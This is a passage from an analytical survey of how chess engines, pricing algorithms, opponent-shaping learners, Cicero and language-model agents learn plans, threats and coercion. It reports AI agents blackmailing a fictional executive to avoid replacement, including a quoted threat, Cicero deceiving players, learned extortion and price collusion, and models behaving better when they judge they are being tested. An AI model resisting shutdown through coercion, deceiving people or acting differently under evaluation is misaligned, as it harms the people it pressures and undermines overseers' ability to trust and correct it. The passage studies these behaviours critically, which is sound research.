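*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2023) describes a position in which a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop to g5, lets Black attack it with a pawn move to h6, and then retreats it to e3. This seemingly pointless detour draws out a pawn move that weakens the squares around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up a queen for a knight and a bishop, 9 points for 6, and still have the better position, but would be losing if the pawn were not on h6.

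A probe would detect no sacrifice and no change in material in the position after the bishop reaches g5, and it would detect that White is behind in material in the position after the sacrifice. Neither result would show that the bishop move prepared the sacrifice.

Such a concept can be defined by following a game over several moves. In *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces*, Banaee and Lowry (2026) score each position on seven scales, including material, mobility and pressure, so that a game traces a path through a seven-dimensional space. They recognise a strategy, such as a king attack, when the path stays inside a certain region for consecutive moves and heads towards its centre. In a 1961 game between Petrosian and Pachman, White's path stayed in the region for positional sacrifices for two moves after White gave up a rook for a less valuable piece, which agreed with expert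 commentary. Banaee and Lowry drew the regions by hand and present only two games, so their work illustrates a definition but provides no evidence about any chess program.

A single position's activations can still contain information about a plan, as the look-ahead in Leela's network shows. But training a probe requires labelled examples, and people can't label a plan they have no concept of.

### Separating the best line from worse ones

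Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction v in a layer's activation space. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves, since these positions were likely to involve something the network had learned late in training. They ran the tree search on each position and took the line it chose, along with lines that had lower values or fewer visits. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally.

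Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the best line and z⁻ₜ those after t moves of a worse one. The method then solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries and T is the length of the line. As in a sparse probe, most entries end up at zero. (Taken literally, the formula allows every entry to be zero, so a solver also needs a margin by which the left side must exceed the right.)

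Suppose a layer had only three activations, with these values:

| | Best line | Worse line |
|---|---|---|
| After one move | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 2) |
| After two moves | (3, 2, 1) | (2, 3, 1) |

With a margin of 1, the solution is v = (1, 0, 0), which uses only the first activation. That activation is higher on the best line at both steps, 2 against 1 and then 3 against 2. No single cut-off separates the lines, however, because the activation is 2 at the first step of the best line and also at the second step of the other. A researcher can use it to tell the lines apart only by comparing positions at the same step.

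For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. This matters for threats such as the mate in the beginners' position, which is absent from Black's best line but appears in the line that begins with the knight move to f6. A method that compares the two lines might find the threat.

Two lines also differ in many ways unrelated to why one is better. Schut and colleagues therefore added worse lines that share at least the first move of the best line, and v has to separate these from it too. Finding such a direction still proves little, because the layer they mainly studied has 16,384 activations and there are far fewer inequalities to satisfy, so some direction will almost always fit.

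### Keeping the directions that are teachable and new

To find out which directions captured something reusable, Schut and colleagues tested whether another network could learn from them. For each direction, they collected more positions, called prototypes, in which the same inequalities held between the best line and a worse one. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to match the final version's policy on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

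In the examples presented, students learned faster from prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student played held-out prototypes as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 further steps of self-play training. Filtering out directions that failed this teaching test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The held-out positions rule out simple memorisation, so the prototypes for a direction must share something that a network can learn. But students taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions than students taught with random positions did, so part of the benefit may come from prototypes being more instructive in general. The teaching experiment also doesn't test whether AlphaZero uses v to choose moves.

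The next filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmaster games, then counted the independent directions needed to describe each set of activations. In the last layer of the network's main body, AlphaZero's games needed 8,269 directions and human games needed 7,857. The counts for the raw inputs were nearly equal (728 and 730), so greater variety on the board does not explain the gap in the activations.

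They then tried to rebuild each v from k of the main directions in human games, and again from k of those in AlphaZero's games. They kept v only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the directions that had passed the teaching test, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. Because the score measures how well a direction fits the positions that arise in each set of games, a plan that grandmasters understand but rarely get to play could count as novel.

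### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster worked on a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first attempted puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described any concept in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

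| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. For the concept behind the bishop detour, one grandmaster solved 0 of 4 puzzles before and 2 of 4 afterwards.

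Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. That standard error looks too small. If the changes for individual concepts are whole numbers, with 8 positive, 3 zero and 2 negative, and they total 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts is at least 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors, which is still suggestive but much weaker evidence.

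Schut and colleagues report no control group for the grandmasters. They assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but with four per concept, one test could easily have been harder than the other. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general, but argue that players at this level already do. A grandmaster who has just seen a dozen puzzles with surprising solutions might still look for such moves more than usual. A comparison group could have studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated concepts before taking the same final test. The student networks had a comparison of this kind, so they provide better evidence than the grandmasters that the concepts can be taught.

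### Contrastive sparse autoencoders

The method used on AlphaZero finds one direction at a time. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, tried to find many at once in a Leela network. A sparse autoencoder is like a transcoder, but it reconstructs its own input activations. Poupart's autoencoder had 2,048 units, of which about 73 were active at a time.

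The autoencoder receives the activations for the starting position joined to those for a later position, from either the best line or a worse one. Poupart divided the units into a common group c, meant to describe the starting position, and a differentiating group d, meant to describe what changes along the line. Training adds the penalty

‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

where + and − mark the best and worse lines and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The first term pushes the common units to take the same values on both lines. The second penalises any differentiating unit that is active on both. A unit with the value 0.8 on each line adds 0.64 to the penalty, but a unit with 0.8 on one line and 0 on the other adds nothing.

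Poupart interpreted some units by looking at the positions that activated them most. One seemed to respond to threats by rooks, including a black rook that could give check and a white rook that could take a knight. Another seemed to concern the protection of pieces. Poupart says these examples were cherry-picked and gives no figures for how often the units respond to anything else.

The results are weak. A probe trained on the differentiating units to tell the best lines from worse ones reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.566. A probe on the common units, which should carry almost no information about this, scored 0.537, and one on all units together scored 0.578. Guessing would score about 0.5 if both kinds of line were equally frequent. Poupart writes that the common units did better than the differentiating ones, but the published figures show the opposite.

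The lines themselves may be part of the problem. Poupart chose moves by combining the network's raw outputs, without a full tree search, and most of the combinations tested lost more games than they won against the network's policy output alone. Some "best" lines may therefore have been no better than the lines they were paired with. Other units responded to one particular square or line of play, so they worked more like entries in a look-up table than like concepts.

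Sparse autoencoders don't necessarily improve on a network's own channels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), every interpretable unit an autoencoder found was already present in one of the network's channels. For the movements of the player and boxes, the channels scored 5.9% higher on average than the autoencoder's units.

### Putting the difference into words

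If AlphaZero's plans have no human name, the difference between its lines should be hard to describe. Schut and colleagues say that the concept behind the bishop detour involves using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. They concede that the similarity between the two examples may not be obvious.

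Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked language models to describe such differences for Stockfish's moves. Each model wrote a short program, called a motif, that should return true for positions reached after the best move and false for those reached after a weaker one. They also tested each motif on positions from lines that began with the best move but later lost the advantage. "Black has a pawn on d6" could separate the first two groups and still be true in the third, because it describes an incidental feature of the position. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

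Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1% when asked directly and 29.6%, the best result of any model, after first building a collection of motifs that were more common in winning positions. Choosing the best motif for each position from all eight models' selections, with the answers known, gave 66.0%. Many of the differences therefore had good short descriptions that the models failed to pick. Press and Golubev tested only whether a motif fits the positions, not whether the engine represents it.

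### Categories that do not match ours

Lomasov and colleagues called the late layers of their chess network "alien" because six human labels fitted them poorly. Directions derived from AlphaZero's own choices are better evidence of unfamiliar categories, especially when a student network can learn from them. They indicate that AlphaZero's network contains strategic structure that applies across many positions, not just a score for each outcome.

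It is unclear how unfamiliar that structure is. A single direction may mix several unrelated ideas, which would also make its examples hard to summarise. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero often combines known ideas in positions where people would not think to apply them, partly because it puts less weight on material. When they compared the concept behind the bishop detour with human-labelled concepts, they found links to both gaining space and recapturing pieces, but it matched neither.

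An agent's categories for dealing with people could differ from ours in the same way. Chess has no coercion, so experiments on chess agents can't test this. But an agent that learned to negotiate might have separate features for threatening to destroy property, reveal a secret or withhold a payment, much as Leela Zero's Go network has separate channels for ladders in different directions. A probe trained on the first two kinds of threat could then miss the third.

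Alternatively, the agent might have a single broad feature for any proposal that the other side would lose by refusing, which would cover sales as well as extortion. If the feature were active in 100 extortions and 900 sales, an alarm based on it would catch all 100 extortions, but nine out of ten alarms would be for sales.

A developer who found all the narrow features could combine them into one detector. The wide feature is harder to fix because distinguishing extortion from trade requires a baseline that an agent trained only on its own payoffs may not have needed to represent.

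## Threats learned from payoffs when interests partly conflict

Coercion doesn't help a chess program, because whatever its opponent loses, it gains. In a mixed-motive game, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, a program that only compares payoffs can end up making threats that work. Whether it does depends on which moves are available and whether the program accounts for the other side's payoffs as well as its own.

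### Entry deterrence

Suppose one firm (the incumbent) is the only seller in a market, and another (the entrant) is deciding whether to enter. If the entrant comes in, the incumbent can share the market or start a price war.

| Outcome | Incumbent's payoff | Entrant's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 10 | 0 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent shares | 4 | 3 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent starts a price war | 1 | −2 |

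Backward induction works back from the end of the game, as minimax does, but it assumes that each player maximises its own payoff. After entry, the incumbent gets 4 by sharing and 1 by fighting, so it shares. The entrant therefore gets 3 by entering and 0 by staying out, so it enters. The search discards the price war because the incumbent would get less by fighting than by sharing, even though an entrant who expected a price war would stay out.

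The result changes if the incumbent can act before the entrant decides. For a fee of 1, the incumbent can sign a contract that makes it pay a third party 5 if it ever shares the market. After signing, it would get 1 − 1 = 0 by fighting and 4 − 1 − 5 = −2 by sharing, so it would fight. The entrant would then get −2 by entering and 0 by staying out, so it stays out, and the incumbent gets 10 − 1 = 9. Since 9 is more than the 4 it would get without the contract, the same search selects signing. The search thus finds a commitment of the kind Schelling described without any rule about threats, and the price war appears only in a branch that nobody plays.

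The search needs the entrant's payoffs to give the threat any value. Minimax ignores them and assumes the entrant will do whatever is worst for the incumbent, which is to enter whether or not the incumbent signs. It would therefore value signing at 0 and not signing at 4, and would never sign.

### Pricing programs that answer price cuts

Programs can also learn by trial and error to respond to rivals, without searching a tree. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated two firms that sell similar products at a cost of 1 per unit. In every period, each firm chooses one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The competitive price is about 1.47, and firms maximising their joint profit would charge about 1.93.

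Each firm's program remembers only the last pair of prices, so it distinguishes 15 × 15 = 225 states. For each state it stores 15 numbers, one for every price it could charge next, which estimate the total future profit. This method is called Q-learning. After charging price a in state s, earning profit π and reaching state s′, the program updates one of its 3,375 entries:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

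The learning rate α was 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ, which discounts future profit, was 0.95. Each program usually charges the price with the highest entry but sometimes tries a random one, less often as training continues. The programs start with no knowledge of demand and cannot communicate.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, typically for hundreds of thousands of periods or more. They measured the profit gain, which is 0% at competitive profits and 100% at monopoly profits. The gain ranged from 70% to 90% across learning settings and was 85% in the main experiment.

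The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program charged about 1.54 in the next period, whatever the size of the cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. Under the study's demand formula, each firm earns 0.323 per period when both charge 1.78. A firm that cuts to 1.62 earns 0.355, a gain of 0.032. If both then charge 1.54, each earns 0.250, which is 0.073 less than at 1.78, so one period of price war outweighs the gain from the cut. In more than 95% of cases, the response made the cut unprofitable.

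Programs without memory, which cannot respond to a price cut, made only modest profit gains. When programs had memory but discounted the future heavily (δ = 0.35), the gain fell to 16%. Both results fit the view that prices stay high because retaliation lowers the expected payoff from a price cut.

This is the clearest case of a working threat from an agent that stores only expected payoffs. The firm retaliates because, in the row for last prices of 1.78 and 1.62, a low price has the highest expected payoff. No entry records an agreement, a cheat or a punishment. Calvano and colleagues also found that the learned prices were rarely optimal in every state, and that the average loss across all states was 1.8%. A firm that recalculated after each cut might therefore not retaliate, but the finished table is fixed, so it works as a commitment to do so.

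### Whether the price war is a punishment

Economists disagree about this interpretation. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), later work by Calvano and colleagues calls collusion genuine if a reward-punishment scheme sustains it, and spurious if the programs have merely failed to find profitable price cuts. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) treats the learned policies as an implicit punishment scheme. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, conclude that there is no such scheme.

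They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and tested them with learning switched off. The forced one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as in the original study. But when they forced a program to raise its price, its rival also responded with a low price in 960 pairs, as Epivent and Lambin had found. In 914 pairs, all 225 states eventually led back to the same price or cycle of prices, so prices in those pairs would have recovered after any disturbance.

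This explains why prices return but not why they first fall so far. A random choice from the 15 prices would average 1.70, but Calvano and colleagues' programs responded with about 1.54. After small cuts, both programs went below the forced price before recovering, which would be odd if they were simply drifting back. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also concede that a punishment rule could respond to increases as well as cuts.

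Their other tests are harder to answer. They calculated the best possible plan against each program's fixed partner, allowing repeated deviations, and found that it raised profit by 17.5% on average. The price war deters a single cut followed by a return to normal, but it doesn't deter a rival that can plan around it. When they paired programs from separate sessions, the average price fell from 0.669 to 0.134 on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. And when a scripted rival offered high prices but would respond to any cut by charging the competitive price forever, 77% of programs undercut it within four periods.

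A threat therefore works between two programs that learned together, but neither has a general way of making or recognising threats. The learned behaviour does not carry over to new cases, so by that test it is not a concept of punishment.

Newer learning methods give mixed results. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, replaced the table with neural networks that can choose any price in a range. After 50,000 periods, the average profit gain was about 30%, and 36% of forced cuts were unprofitable. That percentage alone is weak evidence of punishment, since it was 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive. Frick's plots are more informative because they show that, in sessions where the cut was unprofitable, the rival responded with a low price and both firms then raised their prices together.

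Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, looked for punishment in the structure of the learned policies. They drew a graph with an arrow from each pair of prices to the pair that follows it. If deviations lead through a punishment phase, many paths should pass through the same few states. Three measures of this pattern, including how strongly paths converge on one state, had correlations with the profit gain of 0.57 to 0.67 in absolute value. They compared these measures with profits, not with responses to forced price cuts, so the correlations do not show that the shared states serve as punishment.

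High profits can arise without threats. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, analyse a market in which one seller adopts a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single price would have. The other seller can then profit by drawing its prices from a fixed distribution. It never responds to its rival's prices, so it makes no threat. The paper proves that both sellers earn a constant fraction of monopoly revenue.

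### Being deterred and deterring others

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, also copied a running market and forced one agent in the copy to cheat by cutting its price. Q-learning programs responded by cutting their own prices 1.3 times as much, and the cheat lost money. Tran and Yu count this as punishment because a firm that only maximised its current profit would match less than half of the cut.

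They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices against different rivals and paired each trained model with a copy of itself.

| Rival during training | What the model learned | Profit relative to competition | Response to a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | A fixed markup | About the same | None |
| One that copies the model's last price | Keep the price high | 1.50 times | None |
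| One that often undercuts | Copy the rival's price | 1.49 times | Matches the cut in full |

Each row's figures come from one training run. The last two models had almost identical prices and profits, yet only one of them responded to cheating. The other had learned to avoid cheating when it would be punished, but not to punish cheating itself. Even matching a price cut was a weak defence, since it made a 10% cut unprofitable in only four of nine runs.

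None of the models learned to wage the price war that would have stopped the undercutting rival, because they tried it only 5 to 23 times in the about 40,000 responses of each run. When Tran and Yu inserted price wars into training, the model learned to wage them, but mostly in the situations where they had been inserted.

Language models can also write about threats, and what they write can influence what they choose. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which Fish and colleagues inserted worries about a price war into an agent's written plans and found that its prices rose. But the text is still a poor guide to what an agent will do. Tran and Yu found that open-weight models wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of responses but never retaliated, while GPT-5.2 wrote about them in 46% and did match price cuts.

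### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. Defecting is always better in a single round, but in repeated play each player can respond to what the other did before.

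In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies that force a fixed relation between the players' average payoffs. If X is the extorter's average and Y the opponent's, the extorter can enforce

X + 2 = χ (Y + 2)

where χ is greater than 1. The extorter's gain over mutual defection is then χ times the opponent's, however the opponent plays. One strategy with χ = 3 needs only four probabilities. The extorter cooperates 80% of the time after both cooperated, 30% after only the extorter did, 50% after only the opponent did, and never after both defected.

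| How often the opponent cooperates | Extorter's average | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −2 | −2 |
| Half the time, at random | −1.36 | −1.79 |
| Always | −0.71 | −1.57 |

The opponent does best by always cooperating, although most of the benefit goes to the extorter. The four probabilities contain no explicit demand or punishment. Calling the strategy "extortion" also depends on the baseline, because it offers the opponent a small gain over mutual defection but leaves them worse off than mutual cooperation, which would give each player −1. The strategy also relies on the opponent giving in. If both players use it, they will eventually both defect and keep defecting forever.

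### Learning to extort a learner

Lu and colleagues' program, M-FOS, learned to extort without being given a description of extortion. Its opponent was a naive learner, which repeatedly adjusts its strategy to improve its own payoff, as if the other player's strategy were fixed. Methods that exploit such learning are called opponent shaping. Before each of 100 repeated games, M-FOS received both players' previous strategies and chose its next one. Training rewarded its payoff over the whole series, which favoured strategies that changed what the opponent learned.

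Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the learner −2.14, while two naive learners playing each other averaged −1.98 each. M-FOS copied the learner's last move until the learner mostly cooperated, then alternated between an extortion-like strategy and defection. When Lu and colleagues replaced the naive learner with an opponent that saw M-FOS's next strategy and calculated the best response to it, M-FOS averaged −0.71 and its strategies came close to Press and Dyson's.

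The naive learner's payoff of −2.14 is worse than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. Extortion cannot explain this, because a target of Press and Dyson's extortion strategy never falls below −2 in the long run. M-FOS exploited the fact that the learner adjusts in small steps, which resembles manipulation more than coercion.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) also reports agents that extort naive learners into unfair cooperation, and *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) finds extortion-like policies in a game about collecting coins on a grid. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a two-billion-parameter language model in the same way. Its prompt included a running count of past outcomes, and its opponent, another copy of the model, learned after every 20 rounds.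 The shaper earned 3.96 per round and the opponent 0.1, although mutual defection would have given the opponent 1.

M-FOS needs information about its opponent, which Lu and colleagues supplied directly as the opponent's strategy. They did not test whether the network represents anything like a demand or a punishment, and the training required only that it choose strategies with high total payoffs.

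### Punishment without an announcement

Christiano's implicit extortion also relies on a target that learns from experience. The manipulator punishes refusals but never announces a threat.

In Christiano's example, the manipulator asks for $100 each day and launches a cyberattack whenever the target doesn't pay. An attack costs the target $150 and the manipulator $500. Once the target has learned to pay, it refuses only when its learning algorithm tries something different. If that happens a fraction ε of the time, the manipulator's average profit per request is

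100(1 − ε) − 500ε

With ε at 10%, ten requests bring in $900 and require one attack, for a profit of $400. The scheme is profitable whenever ε is below 1/6.

Punishing is expensive at first, because an untrained target rarely pays. Christiano suggests the manipulator could start with rewards, for example by returning $20 whenever the target sends $10. Once the target pays regularly, the manipulator can gradually reduce the rewards and introduce punishments. The target's algorithm learns only that paying leads to a better result than not paying, which is true throughout.

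A person would recognise a daily demand backed by cyberattacks as a threat, but subtler threats are harder to recognise. If a smear campaign follows every change to a company's product, the company may conclude that customers dislike changes. Consistently refusing to give in might make the manipulator stop, but Christiano argues that an ordinary reinforcement learner can't discover this, because it would abandon the refusals before the benefit arrived. An agent that plans with a learned model has the same problem if the model contains only "not paying leads to attacks".

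Implicit extortion can therefore work even if the target has no concept of a threat. A manipulator could also learn it by trial and error, if its training measured results for long enough to include the change in the target's behaviour.

### Agents that predict a response

Many agents that deal with people will have some model of how a person is likely to respond. Suppose an agent wants a supplier to release a file that is worth 10 to it. It can ask, offer a payment of 3, or threaten to reveal a secret, which would cost the agent 2 to carry out. For each message m, it calculates

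value(m) = P(yes | m) × gain(m) − P(no | m) × cost(m)

| Message | Predicted chance of "yes" | Gain after "yes" | Cost after "no" | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 20% | 10 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Offer | 60% | 7 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Threaten | 80% | 10 | 2 | 7.6 |

The agent threatens because threatening has the highest value, 7.6. If the predicted chance that the threat succeeds fell below about 52%, the agent would make the offer instead. The search works the same way in both cases and receives only a percentage. If the model predicted 80%, the agent would make the same choice whether the prediction was based on the supplier being frightened or finding the message amusing.

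Any concept of fear or leverage must therefore be in the response model. Such a concept would help the model predict how unfamiliar people respond. The model should predict that a supplier who would lose a job over the secret will probably comply, and that one with nothing to hide will not, which requires tracking how much the target stands to lose. A weaker model could rely on narrow associations, such as between certain phrases and compliance, and would fail when a threat used different words. One could test this by changing the model's representation of the secret and checking whether the agent switches from the threat to the offer.

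Even a response model that represents fear accurately may not represent coercion, because it can predict the supplier's reply without representing the baseline that distinguishes a threat from an offer.

Better prediction can also protect the target, since an agent that foresees a refusal won't make the threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that the player who predicts less well may even have an advantage, because that player can commit and rely on the other to foresee it. The essay notes that a threatener who commits first can benefit equally from being predicted.

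### Cicero

Cicero, a program that Meta presented in 2022, combines planning with a model of other players. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. The players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time. In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents.

Cicero uses a network trained on human games to make initial predictions of every player's moves from the board and the conversations. Its planner repeatedly adjusts these predictions and Cicero's own moves towards higher expected value, while keeping them close to how people play. A language model then writes messages to fit the moves planned for Cicero and the recipient. Filters remove messages that are likely to hurt Cicero's position, such as those that reveal an attack to its target.

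Cicero mostly chooses its moves first and its words afterwards, rather than choosing between "ask", "offer" and "threaten" by expected value. Meta's researchers designed its messages to match its current plan and described Cicero as largely honest. But the planner recalculates as the conversation continues, so Cicero can promise support while it plans to give it, then break the promise because another move has a higher value, without any part of the program aiming to create a false belief.

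Peter Park and colleagues disputed Meta's description in a 2023 survey of AI deception. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised England protection if anyone entered the North Sea, and told Germany that England had been convinced. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. The messages certainly misled England, and they are hard to explain as a later change of plan because Cicero had already agreed to the move when it made the promise. But it is unclear from the messages which component was responsible, since the language model might have written what a human player would typically say to each ally. Cicero also told a falsehood that had no strategic purpose when, after a technical failure interrupted a game, it explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

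Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) later ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people, with over 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed the people but was worse than they were at deceiving and persuading. Its success seems to have come mainly from choosing good moves, so its record is weak evidence that planning against predicted responses had made it skilled at manipulation.

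## Language-model agents that blackmail or pressure people

Cicero's planner chose moves by their expected value, and a separate language model put the plan into words. Many newer agents have no separate planner. A language model reads its task and any documents that come with it, writes some reasoning, and then writes commands for other software to carry out, such as one to send an email. Such agents have blackmailed fictional people in simulations, and in July 2026 one pressured a real person.

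### Reward without search

Developers first train a language model to predict text, most of it written by people. They then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's numbers θ to increase

J(θ) = average of R(y) over the outputs y that the model writes

where R is a reward for succeeding at a task or for writing something that raters prefer. Suppose the model attempts a programming task ten times and passes the tests twice. Training makes text like those two attempts more probable and text like the other eight less probable. The reward is an evaluation function, but it normally does its work during training. The finished agent doesn't consult it before acting, just as a finished poker strategy contains probabilities and no payoffs.

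Most agents run no explicit tree search, but some systems generate several outputs and keep the one that a scoring program rates highest. This amounts to a search one step deep, and it can make a rare plan common. If 2% of a model's outputs propose blackmail and the scorer always rates blackmail highest, a system that generates n outputs will choose blackmail with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 48% when n is 32.

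Language-model agents also differ from chess engines in what they have learned. Their training text includes many stories, laws and news reports about blackmail, so they can define the word and recognise examples, whereas AlphaZero could not report on any concept. It is harder to establish whether the concept influences what an agent chooses to do, since the agent might pick an action for other reasons and call it blackmail only when asked.

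### The blackmail experiment

In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, a language model plays "Alex", an assistant that oversees email at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will replace it with another system at 5 p.m. that day, and that he is having an affair. In the main version, its instructions also give it the goal of serving American interests, a goal the new management is abandoning.

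In an early demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 listed arguments for and against five options: accepting the shutdown, threatening to expose Kyle's affair, telling his wife, telling all employees, and asking him for a discussion. It chose the threat and sent an email that hinted at the affair but left room for denial. This resembles choosing between asking, offering and threatening by expected value, except that the model compared its options in words and didn't calculate scores.

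Another message was more explicit: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." This was a coercive threat, but in other runs models harmed Kyle without threatening him. Sonnet 3.6 once told his wife about the affair in an email disguised as an automated security alert, and Gemini 2.5 Flash once told the whole company. Neither message offered Kyle a way to avoid the harm by complying, so neither was coercive, although the fake alert was manipulative.

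Anthropic tested 16 models, with 100 runs each. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Blackmail with a conflicting goal and a planned replacement | Blackmail with a planned replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |

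When Anthropic removed both the conflicting goal and the threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone. Blackmail therefore depended on having something to gain from it, as bluffing does in Kuhn's poker. We would expect this from an agent that compares consequences, but a model that had only learned how stories about threatened characters tend to continue might do the same.

The written reasoning often reads like a calculation. GPT-4.5 wrote that the best strategic move was to "leverage Kyle's sensitive personal situation". Grok 3 Beta called using the affair "risky and unethical" but added that it might be the most effective option. These passages show that a model's reasoning can identify both the leverage and the wrongdoing, but the post doesn't count how often this happens. The prompts also told every model to deliberate about its next steps, which would have encouraged such reasoning.

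A model's stated reasoning may not match the computation behind its action, as Anthropic acknowledges, so reasoning that mentions a strategic concept does not prove that the concept affected the choice. An experiment that changed the model's instructions is more informative. Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to jeopardise human safety, not to disclose confidential information outside the company, and not to spread personal affairs or "use them as leverage". Blackmail fell from 96% of runs to 37%. To follow the last rule, the model had to connect it with an email it had not yet written, so some representation of using a secret as leverage probably influenced what it did.

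### A contrived setting and later models

The scenario is plainly contrived, and Anthropic concedes much of this criticism. The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4 misbehave more. They ruled out honest alternatives by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody who could overrule him was reachable. They also put the affair and the shutdown close together in a few emails, which may have suggested to the model that it was supposed to use the affair to prevent the shutdown. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent in an ordinary office would blackmail anyone.

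Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it concluded that its situation was real. In a further 500 runs, Anthropic told the model to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. It concluded that the situation was real in 21.4% of runs and blackmailed in 55.1% of those. It concluded that it was in an evaluation in 64.8% of runs and blackmailed in 6.5% of those. This is a correlation between two things the model wrote, and whatever led it to write "real" may also have led it to blackmail. Still, if the blackmail were a performance for the testers, one would expect more of it when the model concluded that it was being tested.

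Later Claude models seldom blackmail in this scenario, but they also recognise it. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to report full results for its blackmail scenarios because the model so often wrote that it was being tested. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.)

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an attempt to measure how much this recognition matters. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found features (recurring patterns in the model's activations) that seemed to respond to fake, fictional or machine-written content. These features had become more active on test scenarios during training, and several were active on the blackmail emails. On 100 other prompts that tempted the model to misbehave, it normally wrote that it might be in a test over 80% of the time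 and never misbehaved. When the researchers steered against features and directions related to fiction or testing, the misconduct rate rose to at most 8–9%, and for most directions it was between 0% and 5%. Steering against ten random features produced no misconduct.

Recognising the test therefore explains some of the good behaviour, but probably not most of it, since even the highest rate was below the earlier Claude Sonnet 4's roughly 11%. However, steering may have only partly suppressed the recognition. Anthropic adds that noticing a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles, so the model isn't necessarily trying to impress its testers.

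### Desperation and calm

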